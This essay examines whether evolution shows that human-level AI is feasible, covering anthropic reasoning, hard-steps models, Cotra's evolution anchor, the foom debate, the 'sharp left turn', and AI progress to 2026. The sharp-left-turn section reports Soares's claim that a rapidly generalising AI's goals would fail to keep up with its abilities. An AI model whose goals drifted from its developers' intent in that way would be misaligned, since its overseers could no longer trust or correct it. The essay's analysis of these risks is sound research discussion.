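The argument that selection would already have found any useful change would also rule out penicillin and spectacles, both of which would have helped our ancestors. Selection can test only the few chemicals that bodies happen to produce, and no human body has ever made penicillin. Selection is also a bad guide to changes in thousands of genes at once, since it has never tried most combinations. It is an even worse guide to what computers can do, because they do not have to fit through a pelvis at birth or survive a famine.

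## From blind evolution to estimates of how hard AI is

The feasibility argument began as little more than an analogy. When Moravec compared AI to flight in 1976, he stressed that evolution had produced several intelligent animals, just as it had produced several kinds of flying animal. Chalmers's version requires only one example, humans, and the premise that people can probably match what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom found two arguments in these remarks. The argument about difficulty is that a blind search found a design for intelligence, so such designs can't be extremely rare, and engineers should be able to find one by whatever method they like. The argument about computing power is that engineers with fast enough computers could rerun evolution and get intelligence without understanding it.

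Both arguments rely on the seemingly obvious premise that intelligence wasn't hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom use "not hard" to mean that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life, but we know of only one planet with life.

### Why our existence proves so little

If intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, it would still appear somewhere in a large enough universe, and the beings there would find that evolution had produced them. Beings in a universe where it evolved on nearly every such planet would find the same. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved. Because of it, we can't infer from our own existence how likely intelligence is to evolve.

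Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use a story to compare the two leading rules. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Suppose you know this setup and then learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for whichever possibility contains more people like you. Before you look at your room number, tails is then 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing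 that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, so the probability of heads is 50%.

The fact that we evolved is not, on its own, evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve under the Self-Sampling Assumption, because every evolved observer would find the same thing however hard it was. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would create about 10^1000 times as many observers as hard evolution. Even if biologists had evidence that made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely, someone who accepted this second assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. The assumption does not favour the easiest possible evolution, since few observers would then live on a planet as old as ours in a galaxy that looks empty.

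Few people would accept such a bet based on a rule about counting observers. The Self-Indication Assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the rules, but they spend most of their effort on what the feasibility argument can still show under the rule that supports it less.

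### Clever animals outside our own lineage

Our existence guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once, among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved twice. So under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the repeated evolution of an ability is still good evidence that it is easy to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows are closer relatives of ours, and Shulman and Bostrom mention one named Betty who, without having been trained to, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our lineage only about 100 million years ago. They use tools, judge quantities and pass a test of recognising themselves in a mirror, and one review ranks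 them with the great apes.

Such cases can tell us a lot. Suppose, for example, that 100 animal lineages could have become clever, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance. The selection effect accounts for one success, our own. The chance of two or more successes among the other 99 would be about 1 in 200 million, so if we found that many, the odds for each lineage must have been far better than one in a million.

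The calculation assumes that the lineages succeeded or failed independently, but they all inherited nerve cells from the same worm. Eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, and all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present in a common ancestor. The worm may likewise have had some obscure feature that made clever brains possible but took extraordinary luck to evolve. Shulman's slides on the website of MIRI, a research institute in California, therefore leave three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crows or chimpanzees to humans was a hard one, or the worm's nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

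No other living species has reached the human level, but this may not mean that the last step was hard. Humans now dominate the way of life that another tool-using species would need, and every other kind of human is extinct. If the first species to develop technology usually prevents a second, then most such species will be alone even where the step is easy.

### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution offers another clue to how hard intelligence is to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence usually takes much less time than that, he argued, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually takes about as long, that would be an odd coincidence, because evolution on Earth and nuclear reactions in the Sun are unrelated. He preferred the remaining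 possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

Carter attributed the delay to hard steps, which he defines in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as essential steps that are against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose there are *n* of them, which have to happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any given year. The chance that all of them have happened by time *t* then grows in proportion to *t*^*n*. If a planet stays habitable for a time *T* and does produce intelligence, the chance that it has done so by time *t* is

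(*t*/*T*)^*n*

and the average time left over at the end is *T*/(*n* + 1).

Carter at first proposed only one or two hard steps, because half the Sun's life remained. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. Later climate models indicated that Earth has only about another billion years before it becomes too hot or too short of carbon dioxide for complex life. Intelligence would then have evolved about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of 5.6 billion. Five hard steps would leave 0.9 billion years on average, which fits well, and Carter raised his estimate to five or six.

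The economist Robin Hanson uses an analogy with picking locks to explain how these steps can differ enormously in difficulty without the dates showing it. Suppose burglars each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the burglars who succeed, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones each take around a quarter of an hour, because anyone who needed much longer ran out of time. A lock that takes a million years on average would also take these burglars about a quarter of an hour.

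We can therefore infer little from timing about how hard each step was, but timing does limit how many there were. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have succeeded as early as ours. With 20, the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is two in ten billion. So our ancestors can't have relied on luck at hundreds of separate points, and ordinary evolution must have produced most of the changes that led to us.

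Shulman and Bostrom also conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If there were five steps and the last has just happened, the other four should be scattered evenly over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the last six million years is about 0.5%.

This test would not detect one kind of bad luck. Suppose that most planets quickly evolve nerve cells that can never support human intelligence, and that animals with these cells prevent a better kind from evolving. Very few planets would then produce intelligence, but those few would have the same timetable as Earth.

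### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether Carter's model is needed at all. It examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

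An event can seem unique for other reasons, such as the extinction of every other lineage in which it occurred. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of plants absorbed a bacterium that could photosynthesise. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them. Alternatively, the first occurrence of an event may prevent another. For example, life filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which it had begun.

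Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any particular reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed, but Mills and colleagues offer several, chiefly a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history to date. On this account, humans appeared late because Earth was uninhabitable for them until recently, not because evolution needed billions of years of luck.

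They don't claim to have refuted Carter. The rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely, which would make it a hard step in geology instead of biology. Telescopes may help to decide. If neither photosynthesis nor the build-up of oxygen is hard, astronomers should find oxygen in the air of many Earth-like planets that are old enough.

The answer matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. Engineers don't have to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell, so the difficulty of those steps doesn't make AI any harder. Hard steps matter for AI only if they came after brains appeared. Suppose Earth became habitable for large land animals 400 million years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Humans then arrived 29% of the way through that period. If three hard steps had to happen within it, human-level intelligence would have evolved that early on only about 2% of the planets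 where it evolved in time. Like the evidence from octopuses and crows, this suggests that evolution needed little luck once animals had working nervous systems, although it doesn't rule out one very lucky step.

### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution needed no special luck, it may have needed more trial and error than any computer could repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimated this from the number of neurons alive at any time. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10^24 neurons, and they added another factor of ten to cover all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate 10^34 neurons at once. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from 1 to 10^10 FLOP per second, depending on the detail, so the computer would need between 10^34 and 10^44 FLOP per second. (They give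 the lower end as 10^31, which doesn't follow from their other figures.)

The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of progress would make them about 10^15 times as powerful, which is not enough to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom expected that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, for instance by not repeating mutations that are always fatal. But they couldn't say whether this would reduce the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

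The best-known estimate of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that the foundation asked her to work out when human-level AI would arrive. According to a guide from the research group Epoch AI, her method treats computing power as the main bottleneck to AI progress. She used six biological quantities, which she called anchors, as guesses at how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, and asked when anyone could afford that much. The largest was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to humans.

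Nuño Sempere quotes her derivation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Nematodes, which are mostly tiny worms, number about 10^21 at any time. If each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10^4 FLOP per second, together they do 10^25. The 7 billion people alive today do about 7 × 10^24 if each brain does 10^15, but for most of the past there were far fewer people or none. Cotra therefore let the nematodes stand for all animals. She put the time available at 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Nervous systems are probably about twice that old, but at this level of precision a factor of two makes no difference. The total is

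10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Computing for a year at the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range takes about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, so the two estimates agree if simulating a neuron takes only a few FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt revised the anchor in a two-month mentorship project in 2023 and got an upper limit of 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

### What the estimate leaves out

Cotra meant the anchor as an upper bound, reasoning that engineers can surely do at least as well as a blind process. The bound holds only if 10^41 FLOP covers everything evolution needed.

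In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere objects that the sum covers the animals' nervous systems but not their environment. Evolution took place in an environment that already existed, whereas a programmer would have to simulate one. Suppose each worm needed a cubic millimetre of simulated mud and water, divided into cubes a hundredth of a millimetre wide. If the computer updated these million cubes a thousand times a second, with 100 operations each, it would do 10^11 FLOP per second for every worm. That is ten million times as much as the worm's nervous system, and would raise the anchor to 10^48 FLOP.

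Cotra's answer, which Sempere also quotes, was that programs that learn to play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she saw no reason for the environments' share to grow. That is reasonable for large artificial brains in a simple world, but less so for the small brains of worms in realistically simulated mud. The disagreement is about how realistic a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, though nobody has evolved anything like human intelligence in either.

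The anchor also doesn't account for the observation selection effect. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in a billion, a programmer would have to repeat Earth's history about a billion times to expect one success, and the anchor would rise from 10^41 to 10^50. If the odds were one in 10^1000, the anchor would be useless. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* concludes that Cotra's bound may be vastly too low. The evidence from octopuses and from timing makes the most extreme odds less plausible for the period since nervous systems appeared, which is the only period the anchor covers, but it can't show that the odds were good.

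### Whether evolution's costs tell engineers anything

Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate with several forecasters. He argues that the resources one method uses are almost no guide to what another will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. We recognize this as absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we miss this only because we know less about how either turns computation into thought.

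By his account, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about designing minds, and how much computing power AI would require given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers did become that fast, but his prediction about AI was wrong.

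Yudkowsky thought the evolutionary estimates were more likely to be too high than too low. He argued that only someone with no idea how to design a mind would rerun evolution, and that because people learn more over time and seldom forget it, they were almost bound to find a method that needed less computation. He had dismissed a similar estimate of about 10^43 operations around 2006, before he or most other people knew that gradient descent would become that method.

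Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits. This is a good defence of the evolution anchor, since a figure that is predictably too high can still serve as an upper bound, but a weaker defence of Cotra's central forecast, which put human-level AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that she forecast spending and chip prices well but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had assumed that each unit of computation would become about 30% more useful every year, while later data suggested that it became about three times as useful. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a factor of about 5 and the second to more than 700.

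The error was in the direction Yudkowsky had predicted. But the retrospective also notes that the completely new method he expected had not appeared by 2026, and that most of the improvement came from building larger data centres, as Cotra's method assumed. Counting computation was therefore more informative than he had thought it would be.

He also gives sceptics a reason to doubt the step from evolution to engineering. If engineers could easily match what evolution built once they had as much computing power as the brain in question, they should long ago have matched animals with tiny brains, such as spiders. A jumping spider has perhaps 100,000 neurons. If each does 10^4 FLOP per second, roughly the rate implied by common estimates for the human brain, the spider's brain does 10^9 FLOP per second. A phone can do a thousand times as much, yet no robot can hunt flies through a hedge as a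 spider does. Part of the spider's advantage is its body, so the comparison is a little unfair to programmers. Still, it suggests that engineers can have enough computing power decades before they know how to use it.

### Training runs in 2026

When Cotra wrote her report, the largest language model was GPT-3, which had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The size of the largest training run of 2026 is uncertain because companies rarely publish such figures, but a one-gigawatt data centre gives a rough ceiling. It could run about 500,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips if each used two kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Running at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, those chips would do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

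The evolution anchor is 25 trillion times larger than that. If the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate that Astral Codex Ten reports, they would reach 10^41 FLOP in another 24 years. A run of that size on B200 chips would use as much electricity as the world now generates in about two billion years. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement, but only to about 10^36 FLOP by 2100.

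Systems trained with a tiny fraction of the anchor's computation can already do a good deal of skilled work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR warns that its measurements become unreliable for longer tasks. Success at software doesn't prove that a system can match people at everything.

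These results make the anchor nearly useless for forecasting, though they don't refute it as an upper bound, since a bound can be correct and still be far too high. Someone who thinks that today's systems lack something essential could still use the anchor as a limit on how much computation the missing part might take, but would have to explain why it should take trillions of times as much as everything engineers have achieved so far.

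The observation selection effect doesn't weaken the evidence from successful training runs as it does the evidence from evolution. Our existence guarantees that evolution on Earth succeeded, but we would be here whether or not AI companies had succeeded. The feasibility argument therefore depends much less on evolution now than it did when Moravec and Chalmers proposed it.

However, these systems learned from trillions of words written by people, whose brains had already evolved, whereas the first animals with neurons started from nothing. The gap between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP overstates how much more efficient engineers are than natural selection, because the text already contains some of what selection produced.

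## The jump from apes to humans as a model for AI training

Our ancestors separated from the chimpanzee lineage about six million years ago, and for most of the time since, they left little behind except stone tools, which sometimes hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. Then, within about 12,000 years, people went from gathering wild food to landing on the Moon. Some writers expect AI to make a similar leap. Whether the comparison is sound depends on what caused the human leap and whether AI training could cause a similar one.

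### Better brains or accumulated culture

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the question in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both used human evolution as evidence. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson expected many systems to improve together by sharing what they learned.

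In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argued that brains are now faster than natural selection because they are better optimisers. What a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies, he wrote, and a beaver cannot work out how to build a beehive. But humans can design an enormous range of things, and language and writing let them build on earlier designs. The speed of brains did not surprise him, since natural selection began by accident and then spent millions of years improving them.

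In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about early humans. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic replies that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing so, and that chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with humans, should do 95% as well. When a reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it wasn't, and said he was only showing that a huge change can seem absurd beforehand and still happen.

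Hanson used history to test Yudkowsky's theory that improvements to the process of optimising matter most. If the theory were right, he reasoned, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and much less with cells, sex, writing and science, which should rank next. But the three most recent big accelerations he found came with the first humans, farming and industry, and only the first of these fits the theory. Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of how fast a process finds better designs. Wolves that use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better can replace the old kind even as the total number of wolves falls, because prey is limited. He was right about wolves, but rejecting growth left him without a measure for his own theory, and Hanson doubted that anyone could be confident in a theory that did not connect to data.

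Hanson thought culture explained the human leap. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he argues that language let people pass on ideas more precisely than chimpanzees can, and that free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for those ideas. He adds that culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support.

A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation invents one new technique, plus one more for every 50 techniques it already knows. If it passes on 97% of what it knows, the stock of techniques levels off at 100. If it passes on 99%, the stock never levels off and eventually grows by about 1% per generation. A slight improvement in teaching could therefore start endless growth without a new kind of brain. The growth would look slow at first, because at 25 years per generation the stock would take about 1,700 years to double.

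Experiments with children support Hanson. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, the children and the chimpanzees each got about two-thirds right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. So humans seem to become better than apes at learning from others before they become much better at anything else.

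But culture alone cannot explain why chimpanzees who grow up among people do not catch up. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees do not do better than people in any branch of science. Hanson answers that most animals refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. That might explain why chimpanzees do not do simple jobs, but not why Viki, a chimpanzee whom two psychologists raised at home from 1947, learned to say only about four words. Other apes later learned more than a hundred signs, but they never combined them as children do. Some difference in the brain must let people absorb a culture, even if culture then accounts for most of the gap in ability. Worden's estimate that little of the human brain's design is new suggests that this difference in the brain could be small.

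In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky also argued from the growth of the brain. A bigger brain needs more food, so selection favours one only while the extra tissue is useful enough to justify the extra food. He infers that extra brain tissue became more useful as our ancestors evolved, presumably because the wiring improved. The fossil skulls also fit two other explanations. Culture could have made the extra tissue more useful by giving people more to learn, and cooking could have made it easier to feed.

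### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called the leap he expected in AI a "sharp left turn". Steven Byrnes quotes the central passage in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Soares guessed that some team would eventually build an AI that could apply what it had learned far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. It would probably not need training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares also made a separate claim that the system's goals would fail to keep up with its abilities.

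Soares's argument depends on evolution and AI training working in a similar way. Natural selection slowly produced brains, which then learned far faster than selection could improve them. On this view, gradient descent might similarly produce a learning process inside a neural network that works faster than gradient descent.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They liken gradient descent to natural selection because each keeps whatever works, and neither requires anyone to understand the result. The history of life shows that a process without insight can produce abilities nobody planned, but it doesn't follow that such abilities will arrive suddenly.

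### Learning that dies with the animal

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He starts from the fact Yudkowsky had mentioned about cats. An animal's brain adjusts itself constantly. At two adjustments a second, which Pope considers a low estimate, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. When the animal dies, nearly all of that learning disappears, and selection passes on only a small change in which genes are common.

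Culture allowed some of what people learned to outlive them. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Brains may have been improving smoothly all along, but with little effect on the world until learning began to accumulate across generations.

His calculation treats one adjustment of a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But a different comparison also favours culture. A book of 100,000 words contains very roughly 600,000 bits. In the example based on Hledík and colleagues' generous bound, selection could add 600 bits per generation. A book of new findings would add 1,000 times as much, although not all of it would be useful, and people had no books until a few thousand years ago.

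Pope argues that AI training has no such loss to end. Companies put most of their computing power into one large model and keep the result. They start from scratch with the next model, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering their work would not help much.

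Engineers have also tried methods that resemble evolution more closely, with a fast learner inside a slower search. Pope mentions one that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learner as on the outer search. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning. To imitate human evolution, an engineer would have to give the inner learner about a billion times as much computing power as the outer search, and then keep deleting it. Pope compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars are no evidence about the safety of other companies' cars.

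### Answers to Pope

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly if AI systems did AI research or sought out new data that taught them useful skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that people did much the same when they worked out how to teach one another and produced material to teach with. He expects that progress would become orders of magnitude faster if AI systems could do a researcher's job at high speed and in many copies. Pope expects a smaller jump because culture let humans use learning that had previously been discarded, and AI developers have no similar supply to draw on.

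Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, he says, people would have counted that as evidence against sudden leaps, so the leap that did happen must be some evidence for them. In a comment on the *Response*, Pope answers that an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true. He thinks the loss of learning at death made a human leap almost certain anyway, so the leap is not evidence that optimisers generally tend to cause leaps.

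Suppose you are 20% confident that such a general tendency exists, and that if it does, a human leap was certain. The leap should leave your confidence at 20% if it was also certain without the tendency, but raise it to 71% if it had only a 10% chance without it. If you are 80% sure that Pope's explanation is right, and would give the leap that 10% chance if he is wrong, your confidence should rise to 23%. So "no evidence" is a little too strong, but anyone who mostly accepts Pope's explanation should learn very little from the human case.

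One reason to doubt his explanation, however, is that some animals were passing on what they learned long before humans appeared. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. Early humans presumably taught one another to make hand axes, whose design changed only slowly over more than a million years. If passing on learning were enough, the leap should have come much earlier. Hanson's idea of a threshold fits these facts better, because passing on knowledge achieves little until people pass on enough for it to keep growing.

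Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but he thinks Pope's explanation is incomplete. Progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those, and in his view Pope mostly explains the sharing and leaves out the last two. Byrnes points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. In January 2025 he wrote that publicly available AI systems could notice a mistake during a conversation but could not permanently correct what they knew. He expects a future method to overcome this, probably more gradually than in a single training run.

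In his comment on the *Response*, Pope describes how a model can already improve itself. It produces many answers, a test picks out the best, and engineers train the model on those. This works very well for chess and mathematical proofs, where a computer can check the answers. Pope thinks that in most other fields the test eventually starts to favour answers that only look good, and the model stops improving.

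AI developers could still end the forgetting that Byrnes describes. When a user explains something new to a chatbot, the chatbot usually forgets it once the conversation ends. In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 36 times as many as Alibaba had used to train its Qwen3 models. Much of that text is probably repetitive, and companies can already train on some of their users' conversations. A system that kept the useful parts might still improve a good deal, but hardly by the factors of many thousands that Pope attributes to culture.

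### What AI training corresponds to

Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and AI training to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to researchers trying out different versions of the code. The size of the genome supports this comparison. It holds about 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, or more than 16,000 per bit. Genes cannot set the strength of each synapse separately, so learning has to set most of those strengths, as training sets the weights of a neural network. *A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack* similarly summarises Pope's view of AI training as "more like a single, continuous lifetime".

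However, a neural network usually starts training with random weights, whereas a newborn animal already has working instincts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this point in October 2025, citing zebras, which can run soon after birth. He called pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, "crappy evolution". A pretrained model can then learn from examples within a conversation, which Karpathy considers closer to how people learn during their lives.

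Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that pretraining is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood but differs greatly from each. He said that people know much less than a language model but understand what they know more deeply. He also pointed out that people learn mathematics and programming from little data, although evolution could not have prepared them for either. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had gone further in September, arguing that animals learn from the consequences of their own actions and that no animal learns as language models do, by imitating examples of the right answer.

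These comparisons lead to different expectations:

| AI training resembles | Expected speed | Expected suddenness |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Slow, then extremely fast | A huge leap once a learner inside the model starts to accumulate knowledge |
| Learning in a lifetime | In step with data, computing power and better methods | Gradual |
| A mixture of the two | Mostly gradual | A smaller leap if models can keep what they learn in use |
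| Neither, as Sutton argues | Slowing under current methods | A leap is possible after a change of method |

### Measured progress to 2026

AI progress has so far been faster than its earlier trend, but the speed-up has been far smaller than in the human leap. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports that the length of task models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes, rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). This length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. If progress had sped up 100,000-fold, as Pope estimates it did with human culture, the doubling time would have fallen from 196 days to less than three minutes.

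In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its September 2026 data insight put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and then stayed fairly steady. The faster period includes the first models that companies trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, a kind of self-improvement that Pope expected to go furthest in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

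A combined index can hide jumps on single tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of about 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% by September. A steady rise in ability can produce such a jump if the games are about equally hard, because a model slightly too weak for one will fail nearly all of them. The jump is therefore weak evidence of a sudden leap in general ability.

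Steady progress does not rule out a later leap. Yudkowsky's Skeptic could have drawn an equally smooth curve for animal brains, and on Pope's account brains improved smoothly throughout the human leap. A better warning sign would be AI systems contributing heavily to their own improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. Pope expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. If Anthropic's figure is a fair guide, that point had not yet come, so the steady growth up to September 2026 is not evidence against him.
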